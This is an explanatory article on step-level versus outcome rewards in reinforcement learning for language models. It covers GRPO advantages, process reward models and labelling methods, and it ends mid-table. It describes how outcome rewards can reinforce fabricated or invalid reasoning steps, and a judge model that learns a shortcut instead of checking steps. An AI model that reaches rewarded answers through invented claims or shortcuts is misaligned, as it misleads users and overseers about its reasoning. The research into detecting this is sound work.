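# Rewarding true reasoning steps: does step-by-step verification reduce fabrication in language models?

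## What is a step-level reward, and how does it differ from rewarding the answer?

A step-level reward is a training signal based on grades for the individual steps of a language model's written reasoning. The more common alternative, an outcome reward, depends only on the final answer. Both are used in reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The choice between them matters for truthfulness because a model can reach a right answer using a statement it made up, and an outcome reward does not penalize that statement.

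Researchers have compared the two kinds of reward since at least 2022, when Uesato, Kushman and colleagues trained models with each on grade-school mathematics in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They measured two error rates. The final-answer error rate is the share of problems with a wrong answer. The trace error rate is the share of correctly answered problems whose working contains at least one incorrect step, which checking only the answer would miss.

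A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Models built for reasoning write out their working, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek had its model put the trace and the answer in separate pairs of tags so that a program could tell them apart.

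A trace has to be split into steps before each step can be graded. According to *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), the simple rules are to split at the end of each sentence or at blank lines, but the size of the steps then varies with the format of the text developers used to tune the model. Some researchers use another language model to split the trace. The method affects the grades, because a sentence that joins a true claim to a false one gets one grade if each sentence is a step and two if each claim is.

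### How GRPO turns scores into training

A rollout is one complete trace and answer that the model produces during training. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model in *DeepSeek-R1* trained by reinforcement learning alone, the developers sampled 16 rollouts per question and processed 32 questions at a time. A rule-based program compared each final answer with the reference answer, or ran test cases if the task was to write code. The reward also included a minor formatting requirement for the tags, but it did not depend on the content of the trace.

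Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is the algorithm that turned those scores into changes to the model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it, with 64 rollouts per question, and *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026), a paper from October 2026, still sets it out as the reference method. GRPO scores a rollout against the other rollouts for the same question. If a group of $G$ rollouts has rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

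$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The algorithm then applies this one number to every token of the rollout. Leaving aside the averaging over a rollout's length and the terms that limit how far a single update can move the model, the update follows the direction

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x,\, y_{i,<t})$$

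where $x$ is the question, $y_{i,t}$ is token number $t$ of rollout $i$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to that token after everything before it. *DRACO* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, describes the effect plainly: a positive advantage makes a token more likely in its context, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero leaves it alone.

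In *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) proved that every token in a rollout receives the same credit, whether it is part of the decisive inference or filler, if the only reward arrives at the end and the baseline is one average for the whole group. Their version of the formula omits the division by the standard deviation, which changes the size of the advantages but not their sign or the fact that they are equal within a rollout.

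### Four rollouts to one question

Suppose a model is asked what year the discoverer of penicillin received the Nobel Prize. The correct answer is 1945. The model produces four rollouts, and an outcome reward gives each one 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

| Rollout | Trace | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Names Alexander Fleming; adds that he made the discovery at a hospital in Edinburgh | 1945 | 1 | +1 |
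| B | Names Fleming; every sentence is true | 1945 | 1 | +1 |
| C | Names Fleming; confuses the year of the discovery with the year of the prize | 1928 | 0 | −1 |
| D | Credits the bacteriologist Robert Koch, who won in 1905 | 1905 | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.5. The standard deviation is also 0.5, taking the four rollouts as the whole population, so the advantages are $(1-0.5)/0.5 = +1$ and $(0-0.5)/0.5 = -1$. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation would give about ±0.87, which makes no difference to the argument.)

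Fleming worked in London, and the Edinburgh hospital in rollout A is made up. The sentence that mentions it still receives +1, like the rest of the rollout, so training makes the model more likely to write it again. The sentence in rollout C that correctly names Fleming receives −1.

The number each rollout gets depends on the rewards of the other rollouts in its group. If D had also answered 1945, the three right rollouts would each get about +0.58 and C would get −1.73. If all four had been right, every reward would equal the mean, and the question would contribute nothing to the update. Mishra and colleagues point out that this happens in any group whose rewards are all equal.

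A step-level reward also grades individual steps in the trace. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) have a language model compare each sentence with supplied evidence. The sentence scores 1 if the evidence entails it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it, and 0 otherwise, as with a connective such as "Wait". Given a passage that places Fleming's laboratory in London, the Edinburgh sentence would score −1 even though rollout A reaches the correct answer. Researchers have turned such grades into advantages in several ways.

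### Outcome reward models and process reward models

A verifier is any program or model that grades a step or an answer. It can be a simple answer-matching rule, like the one used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, or a general-purpose language model with a grading prompt, as in Li and Ng's method. Much of the research concerns verifiers that developers train specifically to grade, and these come in two kinds.

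An outcome reward model, or ORM, learns to score a whole solution by whether its final answer is right. A process reward model, or PRM, learns to score each step. In the notation of Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, an ORM computes $r = R_\theta(p, \tau)$ from a problem $p$ and a complete response $\tau$, while a PRM computes

$$r_i = R_\theta(p,\, \tau_{1:i-1},\, \tau_i)$$

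from the problem, the steps so far and the current step $\tau_i$. Both can learn as yes-or-no classifiers: the developer supplies labelled examples, and training moves the predicted probability towards the label.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI built both an outcome reward model (ORM) and a process reward model (PRM) for competition mathematics in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They trained the ORM on labels from an automatic check of the final answer, and the PRM on labels from people who read the solutions line by line. To rank whole solutions with the PRM, they multiplied the probabilities it gave to the steps. Ten steps at 0.95 each yield about 0.60, and a single step at 0.1 limits the whole solution to 0.1 or less.

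ORMs and PRMs can learn to estimate the same thing. The ORM that Uesato and colleagues trained scored every step, but the label behind each score was whether the solution eventually reached the right answer. A score halfway through therefore estimated the chance of success from there. Liu and colleagues distinguish PRMs whose labels record whether a step is correct from PRMs whose labels record how likely the step is to lead to a correct answer, often estimated by having a model finish the solution many times from that point. A PRM score of 0.9 may therefore mean that the step is probably right or that a solution continuing from it will probably succeed, depending on the PRM's training labels.

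### True, valid, supported, useful

That ambiguity is one case of a wider confusion about what makes a step good. A step can be true, follow validly from what came before, be supported by the text the model received, or help reach the right answer. Suppose the model must answer the penicillin question from a passage that misprints the year of the discovery as 1938 instead of 1928: "Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1938 and received the Nobel Prize for it seventeen years later."

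| Step | True? | Validly inferred? | Supported by the passage? | Useful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fleming discovered penicillin in 1938." | No | Restates the passage | Yes | No |
| "So he received the prize in 1955." | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Fleming received the prize in 1945." | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| "Fleming either received the prize or did not." | Yes | Yes | Trivially | No |

A verifier that checks steps against the passage would reward the false 1955 and mark down the true 1945. Some real benchmarks work this way because a system that summarises a contract or a medical record should keep to the document. Pham, Le and Luu (2026), in *GRACE*, a collection of reasoning traces with a label on each step, count a step as faithful only if the supplied text supports every claim in it, directly or by valid deduction. Outside knowledge is an error under this rule even when it is correct.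 Whether a step is faithful is also separate from whether it helps reach the right answer. In their test set, which human annotators labelled (language models labelled the larger training set), 49.5% of the traces with at least one unfaithful step still reached the right answer. This figure does not estimate ordinary behaviour, because they chose the test set for difficulty, from traces on which automatic judges had disagreed.

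When grading steps, a step is unfaithful if the supplied text contradicts it or does not support it. The term causes confusion because many papers instead call a trace unfaithful when it misrepresents the computation that produced the answer. Pham and colleagues treat that as a separate question, since a trace might reflect the model's real process and still contradict the document the model was given.

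The truth of a step also needs to be judged separately from its logic. Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, give the example of a model that puts the population of Texas at 39.53 million and that of California at 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more people. The inference is valid, but the figure for Texas is wrong. Their annotators therefore judged the logic as if every stated fact were correct, and separately checked the facts against Wikipedia passages. They also labeled each step's relevance, and an irrelevant step did not count against the chain.

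A valid step is not necessarily useful. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) describes a system in which a logic solver checks each step. A step is valid if the premises imply it and it is consistent with them. A model could pass this test with only tautologies and restatements of the premises, so the paper also defines a novel step as a valid one that is not a tautology, is not equivalent to an original premise, and does not already follow from the steps accepted so far.

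Many labels used in practice mix these properties. Lightman and colleagues asked for a positive label if a step was "correct and reasonable", and allowed a neutral label if it was technically valid but a poor suggestion. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first major mistake, meaning a step that states something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the solution. Mixing the properties probably matters little in school mathematics, where a false line usually ruins the answer. It matters more for factual questions, where a step can be false and unsupported without harming the answer, as in the Edinburgh hospital example.

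*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) identifies validity as the property that most directly supports claims about a model's reasoning ability. Validity in the narrow logical sense is not enough to rule out fabrication, because a conclusion can follow logically from an invented premise. Truth is also an imperfect test. Fabrication means stating as fact something the model has no basis for, which includes a lucky guess that would pass a fact-check.

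### Choosing among answers and training the model

Developers use verifiers in two ways, and a result for one may not hold for the other. The simpler use is selection, or best-of-N, in which the model writes many solutions to a question, the verifier ranks them, and the system returns the top one. Lightman and colleagues tested their reward models only in this way, measuring how often each verifier's top choice had the right answer. They deliberately did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions.

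If a PRM gave the Edinburgh sentence a low score, it would rank B above A among the four rollouts, and the user would get an answer without the fabrication. But the model itself would be unchanged. It would be just as likely to invent a hospital on the next question, and without the verifier, that invention would reach the user.

In training, the verifier's scores change the model's parameters. If the scores are good, the model fabricates less, even when no verifier is running. If the verifier overrates some kinds of faulty text, the model writes more of that text in the next batch of rollouts. Using the verifier to select among finished solutions can also favour ones it overrates, but the model that writes them stays the same.

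Selection and training are not sharply separate uses of a reward model. Uesato and colleagues used the same reward models for both. For selection, they ranked 96 sampled solutions per problem. For training, they used expert iteration, in which the verifier selects the best samples, the developers fine-tune the model on them, and the cycle repeats. With their process reward model (PRM), they selected one step at a time, from 96 candidates for the next step.

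Liu and colleagues reviewed the direct comparisons and concluded that process reward models (PRMs) often beat outcome reward models (ORMs) at selecting solutions to multi-step problems when reliable step scores are available. They found the advantage less clear in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards sometimes do better. *Let's Verify Step by Step* compares the two at selection, so it doesn't show what would have happened if OpenAI had trained the generator against the same PRM.

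## Why would rewarding only the answer leave false steps in place?

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so it affects the reasoning steps only through that answer. If a false step leads to wrong answers, training makes it less common. If the step makes no difference to the answer, training has no consistent effect on it. If it appears mostly in successful rollouts, training makes it more common. The GRPO formula gives the size of each effect.

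### What a false step costs

Let $p$ be the probability that a rollout for some question ends in the right answer. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so its mean is $p$ and its standard deviation is $\sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$. In a large group, the group's own mean and standard deviation come close to these values. Now take only the rollouts that contain a particular step $s$. Their mean reward is the probability of a right answer given $s$, so their expected advantage is

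$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid s] = \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid s) - P(\text{correct})}{\sigma}$$

This formula has no term for whether $s$ is true. Suppose the model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, which makes $\sigma$ about 0.49. If only 20% of the rollouts with an arithmetic slip end correctly, their expected advantage is $(0.20 - 0.60)/0.49 = -0.82$. If 62% of the rollouts with an invented supporting detail end correctly, their expected advantage is $(0.62 - 0.60)/0.49 = +0.04$. Training therefore strongly discourages the slip and very slightly encourages the invented detail.

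An average effect of 0.04 is small compared with the noise. Each rollout in this example gets either +0.82 or −1.22, so about 600 rollouts containing the detail would be needed to bring the random error in their average down to the size of the effect. In practice, the frequency of such a detail would change mostly at random.

The formula needs refining because it compares rollouts containing $s$ with all the others, including those that went wrong before $s$ could appear. The update changes the probability of $s$ relative to whatever else the model might have written at the same point, so what matters is how much $s$ changes the chance of success from that point. Suppose 90% of rollouts with a certain good opening succeed, and a false step after that opening lowers the figure to 80%. Rollouts with the false step still get +0.41 on average, but the alternatives get a little over +0.61, so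 the false step becomes less likely relative to them.

*The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) samples continuations of a partial trace to estimate the chance of reaching the right answer. It also counts how often the continuations reach the same answer as the original trace, right or wrong, and this count shows that models can settle on a wrong answer very early. If a model has settled on a right answer equally early, a false statement later in the trace barely lowers its chance of answering correctly.

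A false step can leave the answer intact in other ways. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), a model may make a mistake in its written reasoning and correct it only internally, or it may use memorised knowledge to answer a mathematics problem correctly despite flawed steps.

### Li and Ng's three theorems

Li and Ng offer a different explanation for fabrication after outcome-only training. They prove three theorems about binary rewards and argue that together these account for the rise in hallucination, their word for factually incorrect or fabricated statements.

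The first theorem concerns the variance of the gradient estimate, meaning how much the update differs from one sample to the next. They put it on the order of

$$p(1-p)\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) \rVert^2$$

where $p$ is the probability of a correct output and $y^*$ is such an output. They state that the variance is extremely high for small $p$. As an absolute claim this is wrong: the factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.01. The quantity that grows is the spread relative to the mean, $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which rises from 1 to about 10 over the same range. Their proof makes the relative claim, and that version is sound. It also carries over to GRPO. With eight rollouts per question, the number Li and Ng used, and $p$ at 0.01, about 92% of groups contain no right answer and contribute nothing. When a group does contain a single right answer,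 that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65. Learning on hard questions therefore comes in rare jumps, which may make training unstable, but the theorem does not connect the instability to false statements.

For the second theorem, they argue that a model has to keep sampling broadly to find right answers, so the entropy of its outputs (how widely it spreads its probability over different texts) has to stay above some minimum, which raises the risk of hallucination. The proof derives this minimum by assuming that every unexplored output keeps at least a small probability $\epsilon$. Exploration needs this condition to succeed, but a binary reward doesn't enforce it, and a model can lose its entropy and stop improving. High entropy is also a poor measure of falsehood, since a model that spreads its probability over ten true phrasings also has high entropy.

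The third theorem describes a model that has lost its entropy. If the model always gives the same wrong answer, every reward is zero, so the gradient is zero and training cannot change the model. This is correct, but "plateau" would be a better description than the paper's term, "spurious local optimum", because the reward at this point is as low as it can be.

All three theorems are about wrong answers. Their reward depends on whether the whole output is correct, and no term represents a false step behind a right answer. Li and Ng don't say so, but the reasoning of the third theorem also applies to right answers. If a model gives the right answer with certainty, the gradient is again zero, so any false statements in its traces at that point will stay.

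### The pilot study

For the empirical part of their argument, they compare twelve models in six groups, each of which includes models with and without reasoning training. One group consists of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Most of the others compare an ordinary model with a distilled one, which its developers fine-tuned on traces generated by R1. The table shows some of the models' scores on three benchmarks, as percentages of truthful or correct responses.

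| Without → with reasoning training | HaluEval-QA | TruthfulQA | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 70.6 → 51.8 | 53.0 → 45.2 | 59.1 → 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 38.4 → 11.6 | 36.7 → 6.9 | 32.0 → 3.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 36.7 → 14.6 | 26.4 → 8.8 | 12.2 → 4.6 |

The HaluEval-QA scores need careful interpretation. As Li and Ng describe the task, the model receives a question and two candidate answers and must decide which is factually correct. Guessing would score 50%. Every model in the lower two rows scores below that, and the distilled Qwen model scores 11.6%, which is too low to be the result of guessing.

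Answer format probably explains part of this. Instruction-tuned models are prompted to give the final answer as text between tags, with a person's name as the example, rather than as a letter such as A or B. A paraphrase or an unfinished response could then count as an error, and Li and Ng list incomplete output and mismatches with the reference answer among the causes of error they found. If the distilled Qwen model's usable answers were right at least half the time, at most 23% of its outputs were usable. It's also possible that the model systematically chose the false candidate, and the accuracy score doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

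The other two benchmarks provide a partial check, because the models wrote free-form answers and a judge model rated their truthfulness. R1 trails V3 by about 8 points on both, compared with 19 on HaluEval-QA. This suggests that R1 is less truthful on such questions but that HaluEval-QA may exaggerate the gap. The distilled models do very badly on all three benchmarks, so a failure to match the expected text can't fully explain their low scores, although unfinished responses could lower their scores on all three. Because the distilled models learned by imitating R1's traces, their scores are weak evidence about the effects of an outcome reward.

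Li and Ng also read 200 HaluEval-QA cases by hand. The most common cause of error was a mistake in the intermediate reasoning, and the second was correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer. In other cases, the model's reasoning could have given the right answer, but the model kept going until it reached a wrong one. All 200 cases came from questions that V3 answered correctly and R1 did not, so the sample can't show how often R1 reaches a right answer through a false step. It also leaves out the questions on which R1 improved on V3.

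### The case that outcome rewards favour sound reasoning

The strongest theoretical defence of outcome-only training uses the same advantage formula. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, apply it to whole traces. (Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, is the usual name for training on answers that a program can check.) They call a trace correct if it is logically accurate and complete. Let $\alpha$ be the probability of a right answer after a correct trace, $\beta$ the probability after an incorrect one, and $p_c$ the share of traces that are correct. For a large group,

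$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{correct trace}] \to \frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{incorrect trace}] \to \frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

Wen and colleagues assume that $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, and they call this assumption logical coherence. Correct traces then get a positive advantage on average and incorrect ones a negative advantage, so they conclude that the share of correct traces rises throughout training.

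Training can still leave false steps in place, because $\beta$ is an average over very different kinds of flaw. Suppose half of a model's traces are sound and 90% of those end correctly, while 30% of the flawed ones do. The model is then right 60% of the time, as before, and the expected advantages are +0.61 for sound traces and −0.61 for flawed ones. Now suppose one in seven of the flawed traces contains only an invented detail and succeeds 90% of the time, while the other six contain a slip and succeed 20% of the time. The average for flawed traces is still 30%, but those with slips get −0.82, while those with invented details get +0.61, the same as sound traces.

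If training removes the slips and leaves the ratio of the other two kinds unchanged, traces with invented details grow from 7% to 12.5% of the total. Then $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the coherence assumption no longer holds, and a sound trace earns the same expected reward as one with invented details. Among right answers, the share with a sound trace rises from 75% to 87.5%, so an observer would correctly report that reasoning had improved.

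Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it that was rewarded only for correct final answers during training. The usual measure, Pass@K, is the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts gives the right answer, and on this measure the original model catches up as $K$ grows. They counted an attempt only if its reasoning was correct too. The trained model then stayed ahead at every $K$ up to 1,024 on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. The difference was less apparent on two easier benchmarks, and training brought no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

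They also repeated the training themselves and tracked the traces. The share of right answers with a correct trace began to rise in the first training steps and kept rising. After 180 training steps, nearly all answers to the easier training questions were right, but a substantial fraction of the responses still contained flawed reasoning. Those flaws may have remained because there were so few wrong answers to compare against. On the harder questions, answers improved faster than traces did.

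Wen and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, to judge the traces in these experiments because reading them all by hand would have been impractical. They ran it several times on each trace, applied both strict and lenient voting rules, and checked some of the hardest cases manually. The result is good evidence that outcome rewards can improve reasoning in competition mathematics, but weaker evidence about factual questions, where a false step is less likely to spoil the answer. Wen and colleagues accept that coherence can fail when a bias in the original model happens to produce right answers, and that training could then reinforce the incorrect reasoning.

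### Where coherence fails

Rewarding only the answer can leave false steps in place when the model cannot solve the question. With four options, a guess is right a quarter of the time, whatever the trace contains. *Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA* (2025) found that unsolvable questions encourage traces that reach the right option through wrong reasoning. Taking solvability into account when computing the GRPO advantage produced more correct traces and more correct answers.

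*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) reports something similar in mathematics. It examines training problems that small models (0.5 to 3 billion parameters) initially solved less than 10% of the time. On some of these problems, the models kept getting occasional right answers during training, but their success rate stayed below 10%. For Qwen2.5-3B, these unlearned problems made up 16.7% of the hard problems, while the model learned 14.2%. The successful rollouts for the unlearned problems often contained incoherent or wrong steps. Guaranteeing one successful rollout in every group of eight did not close the gap between the unlearned and learned problems. The updates from these rollouts also had little in common with the updates from other problems, so training on other problems did not help. The reward went to rollouts with bad reasoning, but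 it did not make right answers to these problems more frequent.

Coherence also depends on the model using its trace. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured a trace's causal importance by cutting it off after each token, forcing the model to answer, and comparing the probability of its answer with the probability after the full trace. If these probabilities hardly differ, the model had in effect chosen its answer before it began to write. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 puzzle-like tasks with an outcome reward. The causal importance of the trace fell on 19 of them and ended near zero on 18. Where the trace had become both unimportant and too vague for another model to recover the answer from it, training the model to answer without a trace worked about as well. Causal importance increased reliably only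 on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points.

If the answer does not depend on the trace, $P(\text{correct} \mid s)$ equals $P(\text{correct})$ for every step, so the expected advantage is zero for both true and false steps. Yu and colleagues raised the trace's causal importance without losing accuracy, either by first fine-tuning on a few good traces or by adding causal importance to the reward. This would make a false step more likely to lower the reward, but it does not check whether any step is true.

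*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that outcome-only training changes the distribution of a model's final outputs but does not reshape its internal representations of errors in arithmetic reasoning.

### Is step-level supervision easier to learn from?

A separate argument for step-level rewards is that they are more informative, so a model should need less data. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, challenge this. In their setting every step has a true reward, and an outcome label gives only the sum of these rewards over a trajectory, meaning a complete sequence of steps. The learner fits a reward for each type of step so that the sums match the labels, and then trains as if it had step-level labels from the start. With $n$ labelled trajectories of $H$ steps each, the error in estimating how well a new policy would score is at most on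 the order of

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidate reward functions, $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure, and $C$ measures how much more often the new policy takes any given step in any given situation than the training data did. Earlier analyses suggested that outcome labels required the data to cover whole trajectories, which can be exponentially more demanding. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is no harder, up to factors polynomial in $H$. These factors can still be large. Under this bound, doubling the number of steps calls for eight times as much data.

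The result is less reassuring for language models because they write token by token. The situation at each point is the entire text so far, so covering every situation means covering every trajectory. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss preference training, and note that their bounds are much tighter in settings such as robotics, where different histories can lead to the same situation.

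If each false step lowered a total score, a learner could in principle work out which steps were false from the totals alone. A label that records only whether the answer is right does not contain this information, so collecting more labels would not reveal the false steps.

The same limit applies to their second result. They prove that a policy's advantage function, which measures how much a step changes the expected total reward, can serve as a step-level reward without changing the best policy. Using the expected total itself, without subtracting its value before the step, can lead to a worse policy. But the advantage still measures a step's usefulness. In the earlier example, if the invented detail raised the chance of success from 60% to 62%, it would get a step-level reward of +0.02.

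### Training a judge on outcomes alone

Outcome rewards can teach a model to check steps if its job is to judge solutions instead of writing them. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026), Fan, Cong and colleagues gave a model a problem and a finished solution. The model wrote out its reasoning, labelled each step of the solution as valid or not, and predicted whether the final answer was right. The reward was 1 if that prediction was correct and 0 otherwise, so the step labels did not affect it.

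The step labels improved anyway. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a mathematical solution, Qwen3-4B-Thinking's F1 score rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100 after training on 3,200 labelled solutions. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's rose from 63.8 to 77.7. As a control, the researchers trained the Instruct model to solve problems, again with an outcome reward. Its ProcessBench score fell slightly, to 62.8, so learning to solve problems did not make it better at finding errors.

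Fan and colleagues give a condition for when this should work. Let $D$ record whether the solution is right, $Y$ the true labels of its steps, $Z$ the judge's written reasoning, and $R$ the judge's internal representation of the solution before it starts writing. If the judge is wrong with probability $P_e$, then

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R)$$

The left side is the information the judge's reasoning carries about the step labels. On the right, $H(D \mid R)$ is the uncertainty about the outcome before the judge writes anything, $H_b(P_e)$ is the uncertainty corresponding to the judge's error rate, and $H(D \mid Y, R)$ is the uncertainty that would remain even if the judge knew which steps were valid. Suppose the outcome starts out as uncertain as a coin toss (1 bit) and the judge errs 10% of the time (0.47 bits). If the step labels fully determine the outcome,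 the judge's reasoning must carry at least 0.53 bits about them. If the labels leave 0.6 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, the bound falls below zero and no longer requires the reasoning to carry any information about them.

Mathematics usually meets this condition, but other tasks meet it less well. On a benchmark of agents that use tools over several turns, the average gain in locating the first error was 2.5 to 5.4 points, depending on the model. Fan and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to failures that can't be traced to a single invalid step, such as a missing action or too little evidence. On HotpotQA, the part of that benchmark closest to factual question answering, two models gained only 0.8 points each and a third lost 3.2.

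The method can also fail in mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly became better at predicting whether a solution was right, but its ability to locate the error peaked early and then declined. The researchers suspect that it had learned a shortcut for reaching the verdict without carefully checking the steps.

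## How does a verifier decide whether a step is true?

Most verifiers learn to grade steps from labelled examples, so what a verifier measures depends on how its developers labelled the steps. Few labelling methods directly record whether a step is true.

| Source of the label | What goes in | What comes out | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | The problem, the steps so far and the right answer | Positive, neutral or negative | Correctness, mixed with progress and ease of checking |
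| Continuations sampled from the step | The problem, the steps so far and the right answer | The share of continuations that end correctly | The chance of still reaching the right answer |
| A judging language model | The problem and the steps, sometimes with the right answer | Correct or incorrect, often with an explanation | Whatever the judge model treats as correct |
| A reference solution | The problem, the steps and a worked solution | Correct or incorrect | Agreement with the worked solution |
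| A program or logic solver | A step in a format the program can read | Pass or fail | The exact property written into the rule |
| An entailment model | One claim and a passage | Entailed, contradicted or neither | Support in the passage |

### Labels from people

PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues released with their PRM, has about 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions. *ScalePRM* (2025), a paper on generating step labels automatically, calls it the most widely used dataset of this kind. The dataset's labelling rule was stricter than "correct and reasonable" suggests. A neutral step had to be appropriate, reasonable and correct, and contain only computations that a reader could easily verify. A positive step also had to make progress towards the solution. Every other step was negative, so a correct step that skipped a long calculation could get the same label as a false one.

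The labellers saw the right final answer but no worked solution, because the researchers didn't want to bias them towards one method. To join the main phase, each labeller had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 screening questions, and the researchers kept testing labellers during the work. Still, *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) lists low agreement between annotators, along with cost, as a weakness of human step labels.

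The choice of solutions to label matters as much as the labelling rule. Lightman and colleagues mostly showed labellers wrong solutions that their current PRM rated highly, since these exposed its mistakes. Only about 14% of the labelled solutions therefore end in a right answer, so a PRM trained on them has relatively few chances to learn to recognise a false step in a solution that ends correctly. In the phase that produced about 95% of the labels, labellers also stopped at the first negative step in each solution, so the training data contains almost no examples of a mistake that is later corrected.

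### What Monte Carlo labels measure

PRM800K's labels cover only 12,000 problems. To avoid the cost of human labelling, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. They cut a solution off after the step and had another model, the completer, finish it several times. Estimates from repeated random samples are known as Monte Carlo estimates. If the $N$ continuations end in answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$ and the right answer is $a^*$, the step gets a soft label or a hard label:

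$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[a_j = a^*], \qquad y^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if any } a_j = a^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a trace contains a false line, and six of eight continuations correct the mistake and reach the right answer. The soft label is 0.75 and the hard label is 1. Both labels measure how recoverable the solution is from that point, not whether the line is true. In the penicillin example, the false sentence about an invented Edinburgh hospital might even get a perfect score, because all eight continuations could reach 1945 without correcting it.

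True steps can get wrong labels too. If each of $N$ continuations succeeds with probability $q$, the hard label is 0 with probability $(1-q)^N$. On a difficult problem with $q = 0.1$ and eight continuations, a true step gets a 0 about 43% of the time. With 64 continuations this falls to 0.1%, but then a false step that the completer can repair one time in ten almost always gets a 1. Multiple-choice questions are worse still, because random guessing among four options gives a false step a hard label of 1 about 90% of the time, even with only eight continuations.

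The Math-Shepherd team checked 160 steps by hand from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Hard labels were 86% accurate with a 70-billion-parameter completer and four continuations. Accuracy fell when they added more continuations, which they suspected was due to false positives. They produced their training labels with a 7-billion-parameter completer and eight continuations, so the 86% does not measure the accuracy of those labels. The completer also produced noticeably worse labels when its own training data left out the questions under test.

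*SPARE*, by Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, reports a similar check on 30 GSM8K examples and 56 from MATH, a set of competition problems. The Monte Carlo labels agreed with human labels on 87% of the GSM8K steps and 76% of the MATH steps. The most common error was marking correct steps as wrong. This happened to about a third of correct steps, and to about half of those that required several lines of a reference solution to judge. The formula predicts this for a weak completer on hard problems. With a stronger completer, fewer correct steps would be marked wrong, but more wrong steps would be marked correct.

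One partial remedy is to measure how much a step changes the chance of success. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPRM*, found that many steps with a Monte Carlo score above zero were wrong, so they accepted a step only if the score after it, divided by the score before it, was at least 0.8. In the example above, the false line would fail if every continuation had succeeded before it (a ratio of 0.75), but pass if only 75% had (a ratio of 1). The new labels raised their verifier's F1 score on ProcessBench, which tests whether a verifier can find the first error in a solution, from 73.2 to 75.2. This method would not catch the invented hospital, because that detail doesn't change the chance of success.

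### Model judges and consensus filtering

A more direct approach is to ask a language model whether each step is correct. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared this with human and Monte Carlo labels. The Alibaba team labelled the same 860,000 solutions twice, once by sampling continuations and once by having Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judge every step. They trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on each set of labels, and others on PRM800K and on the Math-Shepherd data. The last column shows how often the PRM's top choice among eight solutions had the right answer.

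| Training labels | Solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
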